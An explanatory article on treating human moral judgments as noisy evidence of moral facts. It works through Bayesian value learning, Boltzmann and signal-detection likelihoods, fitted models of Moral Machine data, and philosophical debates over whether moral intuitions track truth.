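# Human moral judgments as noisy observations of moral facts

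## What is a noisy observation of a moral fact?

Treating a moral judgment as a noisy observation of a moral fact means taking it as fallible evidence of that fact, like a reading from an imperfect instrument. Philosophers have used the idea to ask how far they should trust their own sense of right and wrong. It also matters to artificial intelligence researchers, some of whom build systems that work out what is good from what people do and say. To learn about moral facts from people's judgments, both groups need an account of how often people judge wrongly and in which direction.

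A moral fact here is whatever would make a moral judgment correct. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and some deny that moral facts exist.

### How a system learns a hidden value

The formal tools come from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. These methods represent the goals as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The person never writes this function down, so a system called a value learner has to infer it.

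de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a small example. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Perhaps he wants anchovies. Perhaps he wants tuna and believes that the can contains tuna. The same action fits both hypotheses, and the learner has to decide how much to believe each.

It does so with Bayes' rule. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Together they give the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

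P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is the hypothesis, D is the data, and dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Suppose the learner has good reason to think that Ben dislikes anchovies, so it gives "Ben wants tuna" a prior of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and that people in this shop pick up the wrong can one time in ten. Ben then picks up a can of anchovies. He is nine times as likely to do this if he wants anchovies (0.9) as if he wants tuna (0.1), which cancels the prior odds and leaves the learner at even odds. If the learner had assumed that shoppers never make mistakes, it would have been certain after one can that Ben wants anchovies.

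Other kinds of behaviour fit the same scheme. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the options are unstated. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so pressing the button is evidence that what the robot was about to do had a low reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses much the same approach. It starts from a prior, assumes that the expert's actions are independent of one another given their values, and uses the Boltzmann model as its likelihood, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value.

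How much a system that learns from people needs a theory of human error depends on its purpose. A system that only imitates people can copy their mistakes along with everything else. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the bolder aim of learning what humans care about well enough to do better for them than they would do for themselves. Its author concedes in the discussion below the essay that this requires a good model of human mistakes.

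### From wants to moral truth

In the moral case, *verdicts*, people's reported answers to moral questions, replace the behaviour, and the moral fact replaces the hidden reward. This idea is older than value learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that the convictions of thoughtful people are to ethics what sense-perceptions are to a natural science. He accepted that some convictions may turn out to be illusions, but he would discard one only when it clashed with others that stood up better to reflection. He did not attach probabilities to any of this.

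In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) borrowed from the statistics of curve fitting. He treated our intuitions about cases as data points that deviate from moral truth because of an error process. In a later online debate, he remarked that working out true morality from noisy intuitions is much the same task as working out true preferences from noisy actions. Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the idea, maintains that the statistical analysis applies to ethics literally.

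The arithmetic carries over to moral facts, but they are a different kind of target. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts about a person, such as Ben's taste for tuna. Learning everything Ben wants would still not establish whether he ought to have it.

Errors in moral judgment are also harder to measure. Someone who doubts a thermometer can put it in melting ice or compare it with three others of known quality. If it reads half a degree high, they can subtract that from later readings. Ben's case allows at least a partial check, since he may bring the can back and complain. But nobody has a list of moral truths to test a judge against, and comparing two judges can show that they differ but not which of them is wrong.

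### The promise case

The assumptions are easier to see in an example. Ann has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday she is offered a day's paid work for Saturday, and she needs the money. Would it be wrong to break the promise? Taking promises seriously doesn't settle the question. Ross, for instance, counted keeping them among our basic duties but thought that weightier considerations could override that duty.

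Suppose the hypothesis is that breaking this promise is wrong, with a prior of 0.5. Ten judges hear the story and answer independently. Each has a 70% chance of being right, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Seven say "wrong" and three say "not wrong".

If the hypothesis is true, seven judges were right and three mistaken, and the probability of their particular answers is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³. If it is false, three were right and seven mistaken, and the probability is 0.3⁷ × 0.7³. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1, and the probability that breaking the promise is wrong rises from 0.5 to about 0.97.

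That is a lot of confidence to get from ten modestly reliable people. One such judge would have raised the probability only to 0.7. The result depends on three assumptions.

The seven votes support the hypothesis only if the judges are right more than half the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 5 to 1 and the posterior to 0.84. At 50%, the posterior equals the prior. At 30%, the same seven votes lower the hypothesis's probability to 0.03. The learner can't tell from the votes alone which accuracy to assume.

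*Independence.* The calculation multiplies ten probabilities, which is valid only if, given the truth, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose the seven who said "wrong" were all repeating what one teacher told them, while the other three thought for themselves. Then there are only four independent opinions, one for "wrong" and three against, and the posterior drops to about 0.16.

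*A fact to be right about.* People can be "right 70% of the time" only if something makes an answer right, so the figure of 0.97 is conditional on there being such a thing. The formula doesn't test this condition. It would also return 0.97 if ten people were asked whether liquorice is delicious and were assumed to be 70% accurate. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Minimal Morality* objected that an error rate requires an objective measure of accuracy, and that there can be no error where there is no right answer. That premise is sound, but the reader went too far in concluding that the whole approach fails.

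### Noise, bias and shared error

The 70% figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judges make. *Noise* is error that varies from one verdict to the next, as when somebody misreads the story or answers in a hurry. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, describes an experiment on hurried judgments. People saw words for actions and judged whether each action was morally wrong. When they answered in under half a second on average, they condemned 32% of the neutral actions and missed 30% of the wrong ones. With a response window of 800 milliseconds, the two rates fell to 10% and 12%. The experimenters could count mistakes because they had sorted the words beforehand, but we have no such answer key for Ann's case.

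Noise averages out over enough verdicts, but *bias* does not, because it has a constant direction. Suppose some judges are quick to condemn. They say "wrong" 90% of the time when an act is wrong and 50% of the time when it is not, so their average accuracy across the two possibilities is 70%. Yet if seven of ten such judges condemn Ann, the odds are about 2 to 1 that breaking the promise is *not* wrong. We would expect nine of them to condemn a wrong act and five to condemn an act that is not wrong, and seven condemnations are slightly better evidence for the second possibility. The votes and the average accuracy are the same as in the original case, but the conclusion is reversed. A learner therefore needs to know the direction of error as well as its frequency.

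*Correlated error* is error that several judges, or several of one judge's verdicts, share because it has a common cause, as with the seven pupils of one teacher. In *Minimal Morality*, Hanson notes that our intuitions vary with how a situation is framed, between individuals, and between cultures, and infers that they contain "lots of noise". Only some of this is noise in the narrow sense. If a whole culture is mistaken about promises, asking more of its members will repeat the mistake and make the learner more confident in it.

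### What exactly is the observation?

A learner might record several things about a judge. Suppose one of the ten judges immediately feels that Ann would be wrong to take the work. This is a *moral intuition*, a state in which something seems right or wrong before any argument for it. He then thinks about her rent and answers that she may take the work, which is his verdict. He still has a preference that she turn up on Saturday, because the friend is his brother. Last month he also made a choice to break a similar promise of his own. The calculation above used only the verdict.

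Malle reports that in experiments, people asked what they would do in a dilemma give different patterns of answers from people asked what is permissible, so records of choices cannot simply be treated as verdicts. Intuitions also lack some of what a considered verdict contains. Malle argues that if intuitions are fast and automatic, they resemble simple evaluations, which arise within 300 to 600 milliseconds and do not yet take the agent's particular reasons into account.

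Verdicts themselves come in several kinds. Malle distinguishes four, which differ in what they are about and in the information they draw on. Applied to Ann, they look like this:

| Kind of judgment | A question about Ann | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad is it that the friend gets no help? | Behaviour and outcome |
| Norm judgment | May Ann break the promise? | The action, usually before it happens |
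| Wrongness judgment | Was it morally wrong of her to break it? | The action and her state of mind |
| Blame judgment | How much blame does she deserve? | All of these, with cause, intention and whether she could have prevented the outcome |

The answers can differ. If Ann breaks her leg on Friday night, it is still bad that the friend gets no help, but Ann has done nothing wrong. In one study that Malle cites, people judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how *bad* they thought the theft was, but not how *morally wrong* they thought it was.

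People's answers to two moral questions may not match even when the questions look like opposites. In a study by Malle and colleagues, participants read about a runaway train that a person could switch to another track, saving several people but killing one. When asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called switching morally wrong, but 49% did. The first group mostly explained their answers by the consequences, while the second group referred more to norms and states of mind.

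For the learner in the promise case this gap would matter a great deal. Take a hundred judges, each independent and 70% accurate. A split of 65 to 35 yields odds of about a hundred billion to one that switching is acceptable. A split of 51 to 49 yields about 5 to 1. (The first figure is also a fair warning about what the independence assumption does in large samples.)

The evidence that people separate the two questions is mixed, however. Other studies found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle's explanation is that these studies covered only completed actions and used rating scales, whereas people think in categories, but this has not yet been properly tested.

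People also do not always answer the question they are asked. Malle discusses a study in which psychopaths and a comparison group rated events from "permissible" to "forbidden". The groups differed on the quarter of events that included accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently. But it is unclear what it would mean for an accident to be permissible. Malle suspects that the comparison group instead judged blame, which does apply to accidents, and that the psychopaths did not. If so, the gap between the groups does not measure anyone's moral reliability, and a learner that recorded it as error would be mistaking a difference in how the groups read the question for a difference in moral judgment.

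## Does the model used for choices fit moral verdicts?

In the promise case, every judge was right 70% of the time. Most value learners use a different likelihood, the Boltzmann model, which comes from the study of choice. It predicts people's moral answers fairly well, but it is much worse at describing how those answers depart from moral truth. It assumes that people are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, and most likely to be right when the difference between right and wrong is greatest.

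### The Boltzmann model

Suppose that someone is choosing among several options and that V(a) is the value of option a. The probability that they choose a is

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(x))

where the sum runs over all the options x. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly value governs the choice. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. For two options the formula simplifies to

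P(a over b) = logistic(β(V(a) − V(b)))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Researchers often call this version the Bradley–Terry model. Write ΔV for the difference in value. The better option then wins 52.5% of the time when βΔV is 0.1, 73.1% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5.

The model's predictions depend only on the product of β and ΔV. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that doubling every value and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so saying that people have a β of 2 means nothing without a fixed unit of value.

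To apply the model to verdicts, a learner replaces the options with the answers "wrong" and "not wrong". ΔV then measures how wrong the act is. It is negative if the act is acceptable, positive if the act is wrong, and larger the worse the act is. A βΔV of 0.85 would reproduce the 70% accuracy of Ann's judges.

### Do the arguments for it carry over?

One argument for the model starts from an axiom, proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available. If someone is three times as likely to order tea as coffee, adding juice to the menu doesn't change that ratio. Pitis derives the exponential formula by also requiring that the ratio depend only on the difference in value between the two options. For any three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b multiplied by the ratio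 of b to c, while the difference in value between a and c is the sum of the other two differences. The ratio must therefore be an exponential function of the difference in value.

The proof needs that third option. With only two, as Pitis notes, the axiom is satisfied by any rule that makes the better option more likely to be chosen as the gap between the two grows. Many moral verdicts are a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", so for them the axiom gives no reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula to other such rules.

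The axiom applies when there are three or more answers, but it mishandles near-duplicates. Pitis imagines eleven equally good replies from a language model, ten of which paraphrase one another. The Boltzmann model gives those ten a combined probability of 91%. *LESS is More* (2020) also raises this problem in work on predicting human movement for robots. It could affect a moral questionnaire too. If a judge is evenly torn between "wrong" and "not wrong", adding "immoral" as a third answer raises the predicted rate of condemnation from a half to two thirds, even though the act and the judge are the same.

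Another argument for the Boltzmann model assumes that people perceive each option's value with some random error and pick whichever option looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

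This argument applies to judging better than the others do, since someone can misjudge the strength of the reasons for and against Ann without choosing anything. But the argument requires the errors to have the same distribution for every option, so that they cancel on average when the person compares two. In the moral case, this means assuming that people see moral reasons without bias.

Jeon and colleagues defend the model with a maximum-entropy argument. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. Of the probability distributions consistent with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions. The size of the shortfall determines β.

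To apply the argument to a moral judge, we would have to start by assuming that their verdicts are good enough by the standard of moral truth. Someone who guesses between two answers loses half of ΔV on average, so choosing any positive β means assuming that the judge does better than guessing. The argument may show how to distribute a reliable judge's errors, but it gives no reason to think the judge is reliable.

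The last of the usual arguments is that getting information takes effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent who starts out indifferent among the options and can use a limited amount of energy to find out which is best. The Boltzmann model describes the best such an agent can do, and β reflects the energy available. This fits Ben in the shop, who has a reason to read the label because he will have to eat what he buys. It fits a survey respondent less well, because someone who wrongly condemns Ann loses nothing by it and so has less reason to make the effort.

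People also seldom come to a moral question indifferent. Pitis gives a version of the formula for agents who begin with a leaning:

log odds of choosing a over b = β(V(a) − V(b)) + log of the initial odds

The extra term is a constant bias towards one answer, which the standard Boltzmann model sets to zero. So the more general form of the argument from costly information supports a likelihood that allows for bias.

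### Payoffs, bias and grave errors

In the study of choice, V is the value of an option to the person choosing. People buy tuna for the sake of having tuna, whereas an honest judge answers "wrong" because the act seems wrong, whatever they stand to get from saying so. (A judge who does stand to gain from one answer would need a separate term in the model.)

If we restore the parallel with choices by giving judges a payoff of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, ΔV is the same size for every question, and the Boltzmann model predicts the same error rate for genocide as for a broken lunch date. For the model to predict fewer errors in worse cases, we have to assume that people care more about being right in those cases or see them more clearly. That may often be true, but it is a claim about moral perception, and nothing in the theory of choice supports it.

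The wording of a question can affect whether a learner receives a choice or a judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses annotators, the people whose labels and comparisons developers use to train language models. Some annotators provide evidence about a fact, while others have authority to help decide how a system should behave. Coyne argues that when developers ask which output annotators prefer, the answer need not be evidence about anything. A choice model suits that question, but if developers ask the same annotators whether an output is harmful, the learner needs an account of how well they detect harm.

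The standard formula also has no term for bias. When two answers are equally good, it always predicts an even split. To fit the quick-to-condemn judges of the previous section, who call half of all acceptable acts "wrong", the learner would have to treat those acts as lying exactly on the border between right and wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which lists several of the arguments above, concludes that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one answer to another, which gives suspect answers less weight.

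Finally, under this model, the gravest errors are the rarest. If an act is so wrong that βΔV is 5, only 0.7% of judges will fail to condemn it. This is reasonable for shopping, since few people pick something they would hate over something they would love. But many people once accepted slavery, which suggests that grave moral errors can be common.

### What the model would have concluded about slavery

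Many past societies accepted slavery, which most people today regard as one of the worst wrongs in history. Imagine a learner that collects verdicts in such a society and finds that 90% approve. The figure is invented, and a real one would have depended heavily on whether anyone asked the enslaved. The learner looks for the value of βΔV that predicts the 10% who say "wrong":

logistic(βΔV) = 0.1, so βΔV = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2

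The minus sign means that "not wrong" is the better answer. The learner concludes that slavery is acceptable.

No positive β prevents this. With β at 1, the fitted ΔV is −2.2. If the designers suspect that people of the period judged badly and lower β to 0.1, the fitted ΔV becomes −22, which makes the gap in slavery's favor ten times larger. A negative β would reverse the learner's verdict on slavery, but also on everything else the society approved of, including kindness to children. A strong prior against slavery would help only until enough human verdicts outweighed it.

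The worse an approved practice really is, the more firmly the model also leads the learner to rule out the truth about it. If nine of ten verdicts approve of slavery and one condemns it, they favour the hypothesis that slavery is slightly wrong (βΔV = 0.1) over the hypothesis that it is gravely wrong (βΔV = 5) by about 24 quadrillion to one. This is because, on this model, nine failures to notice a wrong are unremarkable if the wrong is small but almost impossible if it is enormous.

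### Other likelihoods for verdicts

A simple alternative is the *constant flip rate* of the promise case, where each judge gives the wrong answer with the same probability whatever the question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether language models follow a single ranking of seven moral principles when they judge which of two violations is worse. The stricter of the paper's two models resembles a constant flip rate, since it requires answers to match the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair, however far apart the two principles are. But it compares answers with the language model's own ranking, not with the truth.

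If the flip rate is constant, the ten verdicts on slavery no longer favour "slightly wrong" over "gravely wrong". But they still favour "not wrong" over "wrong", because the judges have no constant bias for the learner to correct.

*Signal detection theory* does allow for a bias toward one answer. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, partly to study how people read radar signals. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to workers who label online posts as bullying or harassment. A worker combines the evidence for and against into a signal of some strength, and reports the post if the signal passes a threshold, the *criterion*. Bullying posts tend to produce stronger signals than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so every criterion produces some errors. A higher criterion means fewer false alarms and more misses. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the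 two ranges are, and moving the criterion doesn't change it.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper about judgments of sentences, gives an example in which people accept 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones, a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. These rates correspond to 0.842 and −0.253 on the standard normal curve. Their difference, 1.095, is the sensitivity. A common measure of the criterion is their average with the sign reversed, here −0.29, and a negative value means people lean towards "yes".

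The same calculation distinguishes two kinds of judge described in the previous section. Judges who are right 70% of the time in either direction have a sensitivity of 1.05 and a criterion of zero. The quick-to-condemn judges, with rates of 90% and 50%, have a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. So the quick-to-condemn judges are slightly better at telling right from wrong, but have a lower bar for condemning.

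Signal detection can overturn the earlier conclusion about slavery. Suppose the judges have a sensitivity of 1 but are very lenient towards established customs, so that they condemn only 10% of wrong customs and 1.1% of acceptable ones. One condemnation in ten is then more than we would expect for an acceptable custom. The table shows what a learner starting from even odds would infer from the same ten verdicts under each likelihood.

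| Likelihood | Wrong customs condemned | Acceptable customs condemned | Odds after nine approve and one condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, βΔV of 5 or −5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | About 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for "not wrong" |
| Constant flip rate of 30% | 70% | 30% | About 880 to 1 for "not wrong" |
| Signal detection, neutral criterion | 69% | 31% | About 640 to 1 for "not wrong" |
| Signal detection, lenient criterion | 10% | 1.1% | About 4 to 1 for "wrong" |

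The last two rows use the same sensitivity and differ only in the criterion, so the conclusion depends on how the criterion is estimated. Linguists can estimate it because they sort the sentences beforehand, and a platform can because it has a written policy on bullying. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* proposes the theory for moral judgment based on research on logical reasoning. In that research, people were readier to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believed, but no better or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Researchers could measure this because logic determines which arguments are valid. To estimate the criterion for slavery, the learner would already have to know which other customs were wrong, and then assume that judges were as lenient about slavery as about those customs.

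Even a well-chosen criterion wouldn't make a society's verdicts reliable if wrong customs seem *better* to its people than acceptable ones. Sensitivity is then negative, and condemnation of a practice is evidence in its favour.

Psychologists can estimate one kind of bias in moral judgments without knowing which judgments are correct. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research on the CNI model, which separates concern for consequences (C), concern for moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In standard trolley problems, saving the larger number requires action and obeying the norm against killing requires inaction, so people who dislike intervening look like strict rule-followers.

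The CNI researchers therefore write each dilemma in four versions. In one, a hospital director could stop a deadly virus by giving an infected student a medicine that will kill her. In another, the director could save the student's life by letting her leave quarantine, at the risk of an outbreak. Across the four versions, a norm either forbids or requires the action, and the action's benefits are either greater or smaller than its harms. Someone who answers "no" to all four is responding to neither consequences nor norms. When people took the test twice, a month apart, their scores for the lean toward inaction were less consistent (a correlation of 0.41) than their scores for consequences (0.81) or norms (0.84).

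A preference for inaction is not clearly an error, because some of it may be sound moral judgment if doing harm is worse than allowing it. People's answers to the sample dilemmas are also about what they *would* do, so they are not strictly verdicts.

### Models fitted to moral data

Researchers have fitted choice models to several sets of moral responses. These studies show which principles people hold and how much weight they give each one, but do not test whether the principles are true.

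In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) try to explain how children could learn moral principles from a few examples. In their model, people weigh their own welfare against that of relatives, members of their group, people who have helped them, other cooperative people, and everyone else. A learner watches their decisions and infers the weights with a Boltzmann likelihood. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can use one member's decisions to help infer another's weights.

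The test used a simulated society of 20 agents whose weights the programmers had set, so the learner's estimates could be checked against the true values. After 500 to 2,000 observations, the learner had a good estimate of the weights of its own relatives and group, but remained unsure about outsiders, whom it rarely saw. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also observe that if learners only adopt the values of people they care about, a society's values will drift towards the average. That cannot explain how a group comes to value people whom few of its ancestors valued, and they cite changing attitudes to race and women's rights as examples of such progress. To account for these changes, they add a second process, in which someone who grows attached to an outsider revises their principles to fit that attachment.

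Most of the human data come from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the site collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people in 233 countries.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old or are doctors, and gave each respondent a personal weight for each feature. As in the simulation, respondents from one group had similar weights. The team drew on 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to the first eight answers of each person sampled, and predicted the other five. The full model predicted better than versions that left out the personal weights or the group. In a separate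 sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas that were close calls under the model. This is some evidence that answers vary with the size of the difference between the options, as the Boltzmann model holds and a constant flip rate does not. But this is the difference respondents perceive, and they can be wrong even when they answer quickly and confidently.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) modeled 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. The starting model, which gave each type of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, predicted 75.6% of decisions. The researchers then trained a neural network on the same data and looked for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most. They reasoned that the network would smooth out random quirks in the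 data, so a large gap probably meant that the starting model lacked a principle. Adding principles such as "save humans before animals" raised the starting model's accuracy to 76.8%, equal to the network's. Even a table of the share of people who chose each side in every dilemma would have predicted only 80.4% of decisions, because people facing the same dilemma disagreed. The Boltzmann model treats that disagreement as noise when it uses one set of weights for everybody.

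Some findings bear on how rare grave errors are. In 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and pets in danger, between 11% and 26% of respondents chose to kill the humans. These rates correspond to a βΔV of only about 1 to 2. If killing a person to save a cat is a grave error, such errors were common here, although some respondents may not have taken the game seriously. In a forty-fifth dilemma of the same kind, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to noise, but hundreds of independent errors would not almost all have favored the same choice, so some common cause must have affected most of the responses.

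A learner could not safely adopt the fitted principles as moral truths. To predict people's answers, Agrawal and colleagues had to exclude criminals from the rule that humans come before animals. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people, which the researchers call dehumanization. A learner that treated the model's weights as moral facts would conclude that a criminal has less of a claim to life. The penalty for swerving raises a similar problem. It counts as a moral principle in this model, but under the CNI model, at least some of it would reflect a general preference for inaction.

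More recent work has put the choice models to other uses. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to the Moral Machine answers of each of 137 countries, then treats the countries as voters whose differences are to be settled by voting. Cousins and colleagues fitted models to individual people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their own model, a person may simplify each fact about a patient before weighing it. They compared it with alternatives that included the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision.

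| Model | Accuracy, 15 participants | Accuracy, 40 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% |
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% |

Apart from the Bradley–Terry result in the larger study, the models are almost equally accurate, even though they describe different ways of deciding. One participant gave weight to the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependents. The new model captured this rule and had 78% accuracy, while the logistic classifier didn't capture it and still had 76%. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule a person is using. Cousins and colleagues describe kidney allocation as a domain without a "ground truth", so they also couldn't check whether the rule was good.

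In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 68 people each made 150 decisions about whether one person or a group of three or four should endure painful cold. The one person's pain was never more than the group's total, but it was always at least as much as any single member's. Participants chose the group 59% of the time. A choice model with a β parameter and a weight for protecting the worst-off person matched their choice rates with a correlation of 0.99. That correlation would be the same whether morality requires the least total pain, which would make most of these decisions mistakes in the same direction, or requires protecting the worst-off person, which would make most of them right.

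## Can a moral judgment be evidence of a moral fact?

People's condemnation of an act is evidence that it is wrong only if they are more likely to condemn it when it is wrong than when it isn't. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that this difference exists, but whether it does depends on where moral judgments come from. If upbringing and evolution would have led people to condemn an act whether or not it was wrong, the two probabilities are equal, and no number of condemnations will change the learner's odds.

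### Harman's burning cat

The classic argument for doubt is in the philosopher Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). If you turned a corner and saw some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you would see at once that this was wrong, without having to work it out. A physicist who notices a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think just as quickly, "There goes a proton."

Both observers rely on ideas they already have, but Harman sees a difference in how we would explain their thoughts. We explain the physicist's thought by supposing that a proton caused the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye. If the physicist's training would explain the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. We explain your thought about the cat by citing the children, the petrol and your moral outlook. Adding that the act really is wrong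 seems to explain nothing further.

Harman considers whether the children might burn the cat *because* doing so is wrong, so that the wrongness would help cause what you see. He replies that their belief that it is wrong would explain their behaviour, whether or not the belief is true. He also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, and nobody seems to need moral principles for that.

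However, one thing can be evidence of another without causing it. A falling barometer is evidence of rain because falling air pressure leads to both. A moral judgment could be evidence of wrongness in the same way, if whatever leads people to condemn an act also helps to make it wrong. Harman himself didn't think his argument proved that there are no moral facts. He points out that facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet we can have evidence about the average. Moral facts might be related to ordinary facts in a similar way.

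### Would we have judged differently?

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985). According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, he proposed a test. If moral facts are irrelevant to our judgments, we would have made the same judgments even if those facts had been different.

You probably wouldn't have condemned the children's behaviour if it hadn't been wrong. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect, so for the behaviour not to be wrong, the children would have to be doing something else, such as giving the cat a bath. Similarly, if slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it in the United States would probably have grown more slowly. Sturgeon accepts that some people would make the same judgment even if the act weren't wrong. Someone who hates children and assumes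 that they are always up to no good would condemn them whatever they were doing.

In a harder version of the test, the cat, the petrol and the pain stay exactly as they were, and we suppose only that the act isn't wrong. We would surely still condemn it. Sturgeon concedes this but thinks physics is in the same position. If the physicist's theories were badly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have "seen" a proton.

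Which version matters depends on what the learner wants to find out. If it already knows that cruelty is wrong and wants to know whether the children were cruel, a witness's condemnation is good evidence. But the ten judges in the promise case all read the same story about Ann, so the facts of the case are fixed, and the learner wants to know which moral judgment of them is correct. This version is harder, and Sturgeon addresses it only with the comparison to physics.

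The comparison shows that ethics isn't alone in depending on background assumptions. But physicists can explain how a proton produces a trail and how the trail produces a belief. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list the lack of a similar account for moral facts as a remaining worry. Another worry is that the cat's pain seems to explain our reaction by itself, so the wrongness of causing it would add nothing to the explanation.

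### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary. If it is wrong to burn a cat for fun, it could not have been right. But the learner's likelihood includes the probability that people would condemn the act *if it were not wrong*, and that condition seems impossible.

The usual reply is that these probabilities are degrees of belief. Yeo takes this view in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*. For example, 1,001 equals 7 × 11 × 13, so it isn't prime and could not have been. But someone who hasn't worked this out can be unsure, and can treat a friend's answer as evidence by considering how often the friend gets such questions wrong. The probabilities describe this person's uncertainty, so they don't require a world in which 1,001 is prime.

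This makes the learner's likelihood meaningful, but leaves open what the numbers should be.

Nissan-Rozen (2017), in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, calls the general view *moral Bayesianism*. It holds that moral judgments are beliefs, that we hold them with more or less confidence, and that this confidence should obey the laws of probability. One argument for it concerns three claims about runaway trains:

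- It is permissible to divert the train so that it kills one person instead of five.
- It is impermissible to push a man off a bridge to stop the train and save the five.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Nissan-Rozen finds all three claims plausible even after long reflection, although they can't all be true. Moral Bayesianism can make sense of this. Suppose someone gives a probability of one third to each of the three ways in which exactly one claim is false. Their confidence is then two thirds in each claim and zero that all three are true, which is consistent. Recording only this person's yes-or-no verdicts would give a learner a contradiction, whereas recording their confidence as well would show that they suspect one of their intuitions is misleading but don't know which.

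### What an intuition's origin does to its weight

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a judgment's origin gives us no reason to think the judgment is true. Yeo's model treats a moral intuition like the result of a medical test and shows how a debunking argument changes the probabilities.

Suppose a moral hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the probability of your having the intuition that it is true is 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. These last two values are the true-positive and false-positive rates, which signal detection theory calls the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

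Next, add the intuition. The probability of the hypothesis becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Finally, add the story about where the intuition came from. Suppose your school drilled it into every pupil, so that you would have had it with probability 0.6 even if the hypothesis were false. The probability falls to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

This step assumes that the story bears on the hypothesis only through the intuition. A doctor who learns that a test kit is unreliable, for instance, learns nothing about whether an untested patient is ill.

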